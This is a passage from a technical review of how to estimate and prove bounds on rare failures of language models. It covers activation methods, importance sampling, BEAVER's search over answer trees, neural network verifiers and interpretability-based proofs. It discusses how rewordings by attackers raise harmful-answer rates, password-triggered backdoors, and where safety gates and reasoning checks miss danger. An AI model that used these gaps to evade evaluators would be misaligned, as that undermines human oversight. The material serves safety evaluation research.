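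Their main activation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, runs the model on *n* random inputs and records the activations from which it computes the next token. It splits each record into two parts, *a* and *b*, choosing *a* to lie along a direction that strongly affects whether the rare token appears. It then combines every *a* with every *b*, which turns *n* real records into *n*² artificial ones. The estimate is

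(number of pairs for which *a* + *b* would produce the token) / *n*²

Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is that large once in 1,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the token appears once in a million inputs. A thousand inputs would probably not produce it, but pairing each input's first part with every input's second part gives a million combinations, about one of which would. This estimate assumes independence. If the parts are always large together, the true rate is one in 1,000, a thousand times the estimate.

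Wu and Hilton tested tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion samples per setting. They allowed each method roughly 65,000 runs of the model. On the four-layer model, the reported errors imply that the activation method's estimates were typically off by a factor of about 9. The better of two importance sampling methods, which searched for inputs that produce the token, was off by a factor of about 5, and giving every token the same estimate was off by a factor of about 14. These figures understate the errors evaluators would face, because Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates using known probabilities, which evaluators would not have for a real failure.

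The activation method still did not perform as well as importance sampling when run on many more inputs, which suggests that the independence assumption is the main problem. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because some failures, such as a model misbehaving only after a secret password, are practically impossible to find by search.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the tests without the rescaling. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned zero, while Wu and Hilton's activation method tended to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu's own method divides the event into stages. If one in ten activations passes each threshold on the way to the rare token, passing six thresholds is a one-in-a-million event. At each stage, it discards the activations furthest from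 producing the token, then copies and varies the rest.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about the same, this method was more accurate on two of the three models and about equal on the third. Wu and Hilton's method did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. A safety gate is closer to the second case, because an underestimate can cause a false pass.

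Researchers have also begun to estimate the probability of rare events from a network's weights, without running any inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), this approach beat sampling by a wider margin as events became rarer. But those networks had random, untrained weights, so the result doesn't show whether the approach would work on a trained language model.

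### Estimates and guarantees

If the trials are independent and come from the right population of prompts, a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit is guaranteed to be too low at most 5% of the time. The estimates from extrapolation, reweighting and activations have no such guarantee. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work, and Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Importance sampling is correct on average, but nine runs in ten can still be far too low, as the example with answers A and B shows.

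High estimates are more useful to a gate than low ones because a team can check them with relatively few direct samples. Angell and colleagues had another model reword their requests and used importance sampling to find the riskiest version of each. They then took 100 direct samples per request from Llama 3.1 8B for a subset of 100 requests. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in their riskiest wording.

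Direct sampling cannot confirm an estimate of one in a billion in the same way. A developer can therefore use these methods to find prompts that need more testing or to justify holding a model back. To approve a model against a very low failure limit, the developer needs enough direct trials or a proof, such as one from a search through the tree of possible answers.

### When an attacker chooses the prompt

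Even a guaranteed limit applies only to the population of prompts that the evaluators sampled. Suppose a model fails on only one type of prompt, which makes up one in 10,000 test prompts but one in 100 real ones. The real failure rate is then 100 times the measured rate, and more trials from the same test set will not reveal the difference. OpenAI reduces this problem by simulating realistic use, although *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the simulation cannot measure sufficiently rare events.

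An attacker makes the problem much worse by looking for prompts on which the model fails. Even rewordings that weren't designed to defeat safeguards can greatly increase the chance of failure. Phi-4, one of the five models Angell and colleagues tested, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The riskiest of 25 rewordings raised this to 19%, which would reduce the number of tries an attacker needs, on average, from about a million to about five.

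Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and they did not test attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Their forecast can cover a larger number of similar attacks, but not a new kind of attack.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a population of prompts broad enough to include, with at least a small probability, anything the model might meet after release. Evaluators must then show a much lower overall failure rate. If attackers' prompts make up one in 10,000 of that population, the overall rate must be below one in a million to show that the model fails on fewer than 1% of attackers' prompts. By the rule of three, that takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and an attacker could still succeed every time by reusing a prompt on which the model fails.

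## Proven bounds on a language model's answers to a prompt

A language model assigns an exact probability to every answer it could give to a prompt. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can add up those of the acceptable answers to get the chance that the model answers acceptably. If the evaluator has found only some of the answers, the total probability of the acceptable ones is a lower bound on this chance, and one minus the total probability of the unacceptable ones is an upper bound. These bounds are sound, meaning that the true chance always lies between them if their assumptions hold, whereas a Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated from sampled answers, can miss it.

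The probabilities can also reveal a risk that is not visible in a single answer. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) examined four small models that all refused harmful requests when they chose the most likely token at every step. The probability of a harmful answer still differed about a hundredfold between the models, at least in the short openings that the researchers measured.

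### The tree of possible answers

A model writes an answer one token at a time. Each call to the model returns a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks a token at random according to these probabilities. The possible answers therefore form a tree that branches at every token, and an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. If a model begins with "I" 60% of the time and follows "I" with "cannot" half the time, 30% of its answers begin with "I cannot".

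A language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can give more than 10¹⁶⁵ different answers of 32 tokens. No computer could check them all, but a small number of answers often accounts for most of the probability.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes LLMChecker, an early tool that keeps only the few most likely tokens at each step and calculates exact probabilities for the reduced tree. Even these reduced trees grew quickly. For one four-word opening and five further tokens, the tree had about 17,000 nodes with Gemma 2B and about 255,000 with Mistral 7B, and building and checking the Mistral tree took more than 13 hours. Because the results are exact only for the reduced tree, they do not bound what the full model might do.

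### How BEAVER narrows the bounds

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, keep count of the unexplored part of the tree as well. They first posted the method in December 2025 and have since revised it. BEAVER needs an oracle, the fixed procedure that accepts or rejects a finished answer. It sorts the explored tree into accepted answers, rejected answers and unresolved branches, and repeats the following steps:

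1. Take the unresolved branch with the highest probability.
2. If it is a finished answer, run the oracle on it and add its probability to the accepted or the rejected total.
3. If it is unfinished, call the model once and replace the branch with all its continuations.

The chance of an acceptable answer is at least the total probability of the accepted answers and at most 1 minus the total probability of the rejected ones. The gap between these bounds is the probability of everything still unresolved.

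As a simplified example, suppose each model call adds a whole phrase instead of one token. The first call gives a finished answer with probability 0.70 and two open branches with probabilities 0.25 and 0.05. The oracle accepts the finished answer as safe. BEAVER then expands the 0.25 branch and finds an unsafe answer with probability 0.20 and a safe one with probability 0.05.

| Stage | Safe | Unsafe | Unresolved | Lower bound | Upper bound |
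|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the first call | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |
| After the second call | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

If the developer requires a safe answer at least 90% of the time, the search can stop here, because the model would answer safely only 80% of the time even if every answer in the last branch were safe.

The bounds hold whenever the search stops, because for every possible answer, either the oracle has already checked it or it continues exactly one unresolved branch. A branch's continuations have the same total probability as the branch. The lower bound is the probability of a safe answer if all continuations of unresolved branches are unsafe, and the upper bound is the probability if they are all safe, so the true probability lies between the two. Expanding a branch only divides its probability among its continuations,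 and checking an answer can only raise the lower bound or reduce the upper one. An evaluator can therefore look at the bounds after every step and stop at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

To save memory and time, BEAVER discards very unlikely continuations but adds their probability to the upper bound. The resulting interval is wider but still correct.

The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are exact, but the software that runs a model can return slightly different probabilities each time. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same test on the same model, between 3 and 6 of 300 verdicts changed. A verdict near the limit therefore needs some margin.

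### What the optimality theorem covers

The order of the search affects only how quickly the bounds narrow, not whether they are sound. Wadhwa and colleagues measure a search's progress by its tolerance, which reaches 0.1% once the search has resolved every branch with a probability above 0.1%. They prove that BEAVER reaches any given tolerance in as few model calls as any search that starts from an empty tree and expands one branch per call.

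A branch can never be more probable than the branch it grew from, so any search must expand every unfinished branch above the tolerance. BEAVER always expands the most probable branch first, so it expands only those branches.

The theorem limits the size of each leftover branch but not their total size. Three hundred leftover branches of 0.1% each would leave the bounds 30 percentage points apart. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that BEAVER reaches the most verdicts. On insecure code, Wadhwa and colleagues also tried a rule that favours parts of the tree where the search has already found violations. For one model, this rule proved 73 prompts safe, compared with BEAVER's 54, but needed 30% more calls.

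### Results on toxicity and insecure code

The experiments tested five open models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters (weights), on 300 prompts per task. In the toxicity task, the model had to finish a provocative sentence, and the oracle was an automatic classifier of toxic language. In the insecure code task, the model had to continue a program from just before a known insecure line, and the oracle was a set of rules that detect insecure patterns. Every prompt also contained instructions designed to pressure the model into misbehaving.

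Wadhwa and colleagues labelled a prompt safe if the lower bound was at least 90%, risky if the upper bound was below 90%, and undecided otherwise. They compared BEAVER with a method that samples whole answers and adds the exact probability of each new answer to the accepted or rejected total. This method's bounds are also sound. Each method could make about 2,500 model calls per prompt.

| Model | Toxicity with BEAVER: risky / safe / open | Toxicity with sampling: open | Insecure code with BEAVER: risky / safe / open | Insecure code with sampling: open |
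|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 158 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 183 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 248 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 268 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 207 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 232 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 266 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 149 |

Across the five models, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the model calls. On insecure code, it proved 1.2 times as many risky, with about a third fewer calls. Sampling wastes calls because a repeated answer adds nothing to the totals, and because each new answer repeats the calls for any opening it shares with earlier answers. On these two tasks, once an unfinished answer breaks the rule, every continuation also counts as a violation, so BEAVER can reject them all at once. Sampling adds only one complete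 answer at a time, and this difference probably explains part of the large gap on toxicity.

BEAVER reached no verdict on 21% of the toxicity prompts and 46% of the insecure code prompts, about a third of the total, so a developer would need another test for these. It proved only 14% of all the prompts safe, partly because the prompts were designed to make models fail.

A search took about two minutes per prompt, and all 300 prompts in a task took less than 25 minutes when 32 ran at once on one graphics processor (two for the largest model). A stricter tolerance requires many more calls. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, reducing the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% cut the open prompts from 176 to 99 but took 28 times as many calls.

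These savings are relative to a sampling method that also gives proofs. Ordinary sampling with a confidence interval can take fewer model calls. Gemma-3-12B's answers to the toxicity prompts were toxic at least 68% of the time on average. If 7 of 10 sampled answers to a prompt are toxic, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the toxicity rate lies entirely above 34%, well over the 10% limit. Sampling ten answers of up to 32 tokens takes at most 320 calls, about half of BEAVER's average for this model. BEAVER adds certainty, which matters most when a gate relies on hundreds of verdicts.

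### From single prompts to a population

A bound for one prompt does not apply to other prompts, so Wadhwa and colleagues combine the proofs with sampling. They define a population of prompts, draw 300 at random, count how many BEAVER proves risky, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts in the population. Because the verdict on each prompt is proved, the only statistical uncertainty comes from generalising from the 300 prompts to the population.

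With 95% confidence, the share of toxicity prompts that are risky is at least 14% for Qwen3-4B, at least 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and at least 83% to 90%, depending on the model, for Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. On insecure code, the corresponding minimum ranges from 27% for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. A third task tested whether models reveal real email addresses from a public archive of messages from the bankrupt energy company Enron. For every model, at least 42% of these prompts are risky, meaning the model reveals one of the addresses more than 10% of the time.

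A gate can use these certificates to reject a model but not to pass one, because they count open prompts as not risky. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, the interval runs from 29% to 40%. But 143 of the 300 prompts were open, so the risky share of the sample could be from 34% to 82%. To support a pass, the developer would have to count the prompts proved safe, and only 54 of the 300 were.

The populations are also narrow. The insecure code population has 4,096 prompts, but they all come from 32 pieces of code combined with different instructions. The certificate doesn't cover other code or any kind of pressure the researchers left out.

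### Whether answers follow the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators often read it to judge whether the model is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues tested how well this reasoning predicts the answer. They took ten prompts from each of the two tasks and sampled 50 pieces of reasoning per prompt from two reasoning models. They then used BEAVER to bound the probability of an acceptable answer after each piece.

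On toxicity, the answers mostly followed the reasoning. When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, BEAVER proved the answer risky in 6 of 103 cases for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and in 9 of 301 cases for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. On insecure code, the answers followed the reasoning much less often. When the reasoning contained a draft that passed the oracle, BEAVER still proved the answer risky in 11 of 49 cases for the DeepSeek model and in 80 of 164 for the Qwen3 model.

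In the cases that the researchers inspected, the model had not changed its plan between its reasoning and its answer. The draft in the reasoning passed only because it stopped before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would still have missed the danger.

The toxicity results also show that BEAVER often fails to confirm a safe refusal, the behaviour that a developer most wants to see. After a decision to refuse, it proved the answer safe in only 45 of 103 cases for the first model and 1 of 301 for the second. A model can word a refusal in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance, so most of the probability stays unresolved.

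Good behaviour is easier to prove when a model has few reasonable answers to choose from. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, also track the discarded branches and obtain upper and lower bounds. They tested a small model that plans the steps for manufacturing a part, with a vocabulary of only 53 tokens. For the version trained on half the data, they proved that each of 2,744 test inputs had at least a 90% chance of producing a plan with its steps in a permitted order.

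For a larger model that writes chemical formulas, the average tree had about 13,000 nodes and took about eight minutes per prompt to build. The search went no deeper than 20 tokens. Spieker and colleagues warn that finding no violation in the explored part of a tree doesn't rule one out, because there may be one in a branch that the search discarded.

### A bound that can only show danger

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search only for harmful answers. The total probability of the harmful answers they find is a sound lower bound on the chance of harm. If they find harmful answers with a total probability of 2%, the model gives a harmful answer at least 2% of the time, however little of the tree they have explored. But the method doesn't add up the harmless answers, so it gives no upper bound on the chance of harm and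 cannot show that a prompt is safe.

To find harmful answers quickly, the researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that is associated with harm, much as Angell and colleagues did for refusal. They find it by comparing 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the same prompt. The search then favours branches that are probable and close to this direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the bound is still correct because it depends only on the model's own probabilities.

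The tests used three small models and requests for help with dangerous or illegal acts. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so the lower end of its Clopper-Pearson interval was zero. The guided search found some in nearly every setting and gave proven lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer, ranging from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶. Developers can also use the harmful answers it finds to retrain the model.

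Bounds this small prove that a harmful answer is possible but not that it is likely enough to matter. In one test, the search proved that the chance of harm was at least 4 in 10 million, while sampling could show only that it was probably below 5%, a figure more than 100,000 times larger. In several tests, the oracle only checked answers for forbidden terms, so it would count a warning that mentioned one as harmful.

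Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and ran it on 50 prompts per task with two models, giving it about the same budget as BEAVER. It proved 6 toxicity prompts risky for one model and 20 for the other, while BEAVER proved 8 and 47. On insecure code, it proved 12 and 13 prompts risky, while BEAVER proved 19 and 18. The comparison somewhat favours BEAVER, because a prompt counted as risky only if the model gave a harmful answer more than 10% of the time, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer harms.

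### What the proofs leave out

BEAVER's "safe" label allows violations in up to 10% of answers, which would be far too many for most dangerous behaviours. To prove a limit of 1%, the search would have to show that acceptable answers have at least 99% of the probability. But in these experiments BEAVER discarded about 2% of the probability per prompt on average, so it would need to keep many more unlikely branches and make many more calls.

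The answers were also limited to 16 tokens in the email task and 32 in the other two. BEAVER treats an answer that reaches the limit as finished, so a model that wrote something harmful in its second paragraph could still be labelled safe.

The method requires the model's next-token probabilities, which companies often withhold from outside testers. It therefore suits evaluators of open models and developers who test their own models.

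The bounds hold only for the sampling settings used in the search. The main experiments used the model's unaltered probabilities, but many products restrict the choice to likelier tokens. When Wadhwa and colleagues applied a typical restriction to Qwen3-4B on insecure code, undecided prompts fell from 144 to 9 and prompts proved safe rose from 53 to 189. A developer that fixes the settings in its product can therefore get more verdicts from fewer calls. However, anyone who downloads an open model can change the settings, and the proof then no longer applies.

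A proof is only as reliable as its oracle. For example, the toxicity classifier might accept a polite explanation of how to hurt someone, and BEAVER would then correctly prove that this harmful answer satisfies the oracle. The results also depend on the classifier's threshold. In an earlier version of the toxicity test, raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201 out of 318.

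A judge can serve as the oracle if it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but the proof would then include the judge's mistakes. Using a judge could also be slow. Even the small toxicity classifier took 73% of the time per prompt, because BEAVER ran it on every node of the tree.

Each proof covers one exact prompt. Gross and colleagues found that replacing one word in a prompt, such as "contestant" with "athlete", could markedly change the probability that a model continued with male terms. Proving a bound for all inputs in a given range requires a different method.

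### Long agent tasks

An agent that repairs software or runs an experiment may write thousands of tokens, and individual answers become much less probable as they get longer. Suppose a model is so predictable that its most likely next token always has a probability of 99%. Its most likely 32-token answer then has a probability of about 72%. Beyond about 690 tokens, no answer has a probability above 0.1%, the tolerance in the toxicity and code experiments. BEAVER would stop before it reached a finished answer of that length, so its lower bound on safe behaviour would stay at zero. It could still prove a risk of unsafe behaviour if the oracle can reject an unfinished answer, for example as soon as the agent writes a forbidden command.

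The agent also reads material it did not write, such as web pages, files and error messages. The model gives probabilities for its own next token but not for what a website will return, so a bound on the whole task would also need a model of the environment. BEAVER's oracle checks only the text of the answer, but the harm may come from what a command did to a computer.

A developer could still use BEAVER on a single decision within a long task. The developer would hold fixed the record of everything the agent has done and read so far, and bound the probability that the next command switches off a safety monitor. The reasoning test worked this way, with the model's reasoning as the fixed record. Each bound would apply to only one record, so the developer would still have to sample many runs to estimate how often the agent reaches a situation in which the next command is dangerous.

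## Proofs about a network over whole ranges of inputs

BEAVER's proofs cover one prompt at a time. Researchers who verify neural networks have long worked on the broader problem of proving that every input in a region gives an acceptable output. For an image classifier, the region might contain every version of a photograph in which no colour value differs from the original by more than 1/255 of the full range. A single proof can show that the network gives the same label to all these versions, which are too numerous to test one by one.

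### Interval bounds and linear bounds

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Interval bound propagation, the simplest way to verify a network, starts with the lowest and highest possible inputs and works out the lowest and highest possible values of each layer in turn.

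Suppose a network has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and its output is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval bounds put the output between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because one term is zero whenever the other is positive. The bound of 2 is sound but loose, because the method assumes both neurons can reach their maximum at once. In a deep network this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

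Splitting the region at *x* = 0 solves the problem. When *x* is between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. The limit of 1 therefore holds over the whole region.

Linear bounds can often avoid the split, because they keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. If a neuron's input *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

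ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

In the example, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels *x* and gives a bound of exactly 1.

Linear bounds are not always this tight. On the same range, the maximum of ReLU(*x*) − 2 × ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is 0.5. Because the second term is subtracted, an upper bound on the output requires a lower bound on that term. Any line *αz* with *α* between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(*z*), and the best choice here, *α* = 0.25, gives an upper bound of 0.75. To prove that the output never exceeds 0.6, a verifier has to split this region too. After a split at *x* = 0, linear bounds give upper bounds of 0 on the left and 0.5 on the right.

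### Branch-and-bound

The leading verifiers automate this splitting with a method called branch-and-bound:

1. Compute bounds for the region. If they are good enough, this case is proved.
2. If they are not, look for a counterexample, an input that really does break the requirement. If there is one, the claim is false and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, choose an undecided neuron, one whose input could be positive or negative, and split the case in two. Repeat the steps for each half.

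In a ReLU network, once a case has no undecided neurons left, the network is a single linear function there and the bounds are exact. With enough time, the search therefore always ends in a proof or a counterexample.

Splitting neurons can take a long time because *n* undecided neurons can produce 2^*n* cases, which is more than a quadrillion for 50 neurons. Verifiers usually settle many cases long before splitting every neuron, and much of the skill in building a verifier is in choosing which neuron to split next.

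### How far the fastest tools reach

The best measure of progress is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, solved 3,164 (94%). It proved the claim in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The average time limit per problem ranged from about 20 seconds to 20 minutes across sets.

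| Problem set | Parameters per network | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

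Larger networks are not always harder to verify. The tool solved every problem for the largest network, VGG-16, probably in part because some of those problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. It did worst on the vision transformers, although they have about 2,000 times fewer parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, use attention, which multiplies together values that all depend on the input. This makes tight bounds much harder to find. The people who proposed this set of problems had simplified the transformers and cut them to two or three layers. They had also removed the problems that basic linear bounds could solve, so the 61.5% understates how often the tool would succeed on ordinary images.

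Another tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200 transformer problems, but this is weak evidence that it is better. Few, if any, of the claims in that set are false, so a faulty tool that reported a proof every time could also get full marks. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other sets.

Verification can take much longer for a bigger network. For one set, the organisers describe image classifiers that a researcher trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of images for one classifier and 14.3% for a wider version. The wider version was slightly more accurate (85.4% against 83.5%), but α,β-CROWN could prove it reliable on only 60.3% of images, compared with 66.0% for the narrower one.

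Language models are far larger than any of these networks. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the BEAVER experiments, has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and 900,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer. BEAVER could handle a model this large only because it bounds the model's answers to a single prompt.

The verifiers also contain bugs. The organisers penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, because they were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They penalised only one from α,β-CROWN, on a set with counterexamples deliberately made hard to find. The organisers eventually want every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

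Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that proofs from these verifiers cannot rule out faults in the software, and presents a set of test problems that take rounding into account. The largest network in the set has 170,000 parameters.

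### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs less computation, but its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. The evaluator makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common label as the answer. If nearly all the noisy copies get the same label, a small change to the original input cannot change that answer, because the noisy copies of the changed input would largely overlap with those of the original.

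Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, and let *p* be a lower limit on the chance that a noisy copy gets the winning label. The vote cannot change if the input moves by less than

*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, that a share *p* of a normal distribution lies below. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input numbers.

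Suppose 300 noisy copies all get the same label. By the rule of three, the evaluator can be 95% confident that *p* is at least 99%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the label is then safe against any change smaller than 2.33*σ*. To guarantee twice that distance with the same noise, the evaluator would need a *p* of about 99.9998%, which takes about 1.8 million copies that all get the same label. More noise also extends the distance, but it makes the network more likely to get the label wrong.

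The method works on large networks because the evaluator only has to run the network, not compute bounds that grow looser with depth. But the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's ordinary answers, so a developer that relies on it has to run the network on many noisy copies of the input for every answer in the finished product.

Smoothing also suits images better than text, because adding slight noise to a word does not produce another word. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have begun to extend smoothing to the encoders that turn images into numbers for a language model. Researchers still mostly cannot guarantee how the model combines images with text, writes its answer or follows instructions.

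### Reusing a proof after an update

A developer that retrains a network slightly would normally have to prove everything again. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, IVAN, that guides the new proof with the tree of splits that branch-and-bound made in the old one. The useful splits usually change little when the weights change slightly, so IVAN starts from the final cases of the old tree and skips the larger cases that were too hard to settle directly. It also removes splits that helped little and tries the most useful ones first.

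In the researchers' small worked example, verifying the updated network from scratch takes nine bound calculations. Starting from the old tree's final cases takes five, and pruning and reordering the tree reduces this to three. IVAN still calculates new bounds for the new weights, so a bad guess about which splits to keep slows verification but cannot produce a false proof.

On image classifiers, IVAN was 2.4 times faster on average than verifying the updated network from scratch, and on the aircraft collision networks it was 3.8 times faster. The largest speed-up was 43 times. The updates were small, such as storing the weights with less precision, and kept the network's structure the same. A more recent method, from *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), also records the combinations of splits that a verifier has already ruled out, so that it doesn't explore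 them again.

A proof can also cover future updates in advance. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with a range and proves the claim for every network whose weights lie within those ranges. In the first example above, the weights on *x* are 1 and −1. If each may change by up to 10%, splitting at zero proves that the output never exceeds 1.1. If the requirement is that the output stay below 1.2, checking that an updated network's weights are within those ranges is enough to show that it passes. Wider ranges allow larger updates but loosen the bounds, and the proof fails if the ranges are too wide.

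These methods would suit a gate that checks frequent small revisions of a network that verifiers can already handle. They would not help with a new model that has a different structure. A speedup of two to four times is also small compared with the gap between VNN-COMP networks and a language model.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Ordinary verifiers don't use any knowledge of how a network solves its task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether this knowledge could shorten a proof. They trained 151 tiny one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are only about 17 million possible inputs,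 so the researchers could prove each model's exact accuracy by trying them all.

They then worked out how the models find the largest number. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest number receives most of the attention, and the model copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This knowledge greatly reduces the number of cases to check. A proof can check just the inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and use the results to derive a bound for all other inputs. Wherever the explanation is incomplete, the proof uses the worst case, so a wrong explanation weakens the bound but cannot make it false.

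| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about 4 million times less work than trying every input. But it only proves that the error rate is at most 4.7%, nearly 60 times the true rate of 0.08%, so it could not show that a model meets a 1% limit. The shortest proofs also depended heavily on how they handled the parts of the network that the explanation left out. In one case, a cruder treatment of these parts reduced the proven accuracy from 63.3% to almost zero.

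Gross and colleagues identify these unexplained parts as a key obstacle to larger proofs. Suppose a network has 100 small unexplained effects, each of which adds or subtracts 1 at random. They would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 10 in either direction, but a proof that includes no information about how they combine has to allow for a total of 100. Larger networks have more layers through which such errors can grow.

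Later work has used the method partly to grade explanations. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound and a shorter proof, so researchers can use the proofs to compare different explanations of the same network.

### Attempts on real language models

Two studies from September 2026 combine interpretability with formal verification on real but small language models. They show what these methods can now do, but neither proves that a model behaves safely.

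In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier words it draws on. They tried to prove that a head keeps attending most to the same word when the input changes slightly. Earlier researchers had described two heads in GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, as both spotting repeated names. Zhang and colleagues could prove that one head kept its target in all 60 test sentences, but could prove this for the other in only one. Looking at single inputs had not revealed this difference.

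However, the regions were tiny. The study changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. By its own estimate, its typical changes were only 3% to 7% of the size needed to reach another word, so a proof over such a region does not cover even one alternative sentence. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, each input took about 45 minutes. The results that span several layers are also weaker than proofs because they rely on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, although Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 checks.

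*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) used regions that do include other words. It studied the simplified networks that researchers train to imitate part of a language model and to show which concepts, or features, are active. In one example, the active features for a request about cultivating a pathogen related to biology. After a slight rewording, the active features related to workplace culture, and a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

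The two researchers proved limits on how far these imitations can depart from the original when someone replaces words with synonyms. On GPT-2, the imitations became less faithful in later layers. Training them with verification in mind reduced the proven error in one layer by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay among the top 20. GPT-2's own instability may be part of the reason, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next word 21% of the time.

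Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet track a region through the whole model. They built each layer's region from examples of the values that reached it, so their proofs do not combine into a single proof covering the model from prompt to answer. An explanation that changes when a synonym replaces a word in the prompt is also a poor basis for a short proof about many prompts.

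### What faster computers and better provers could fix

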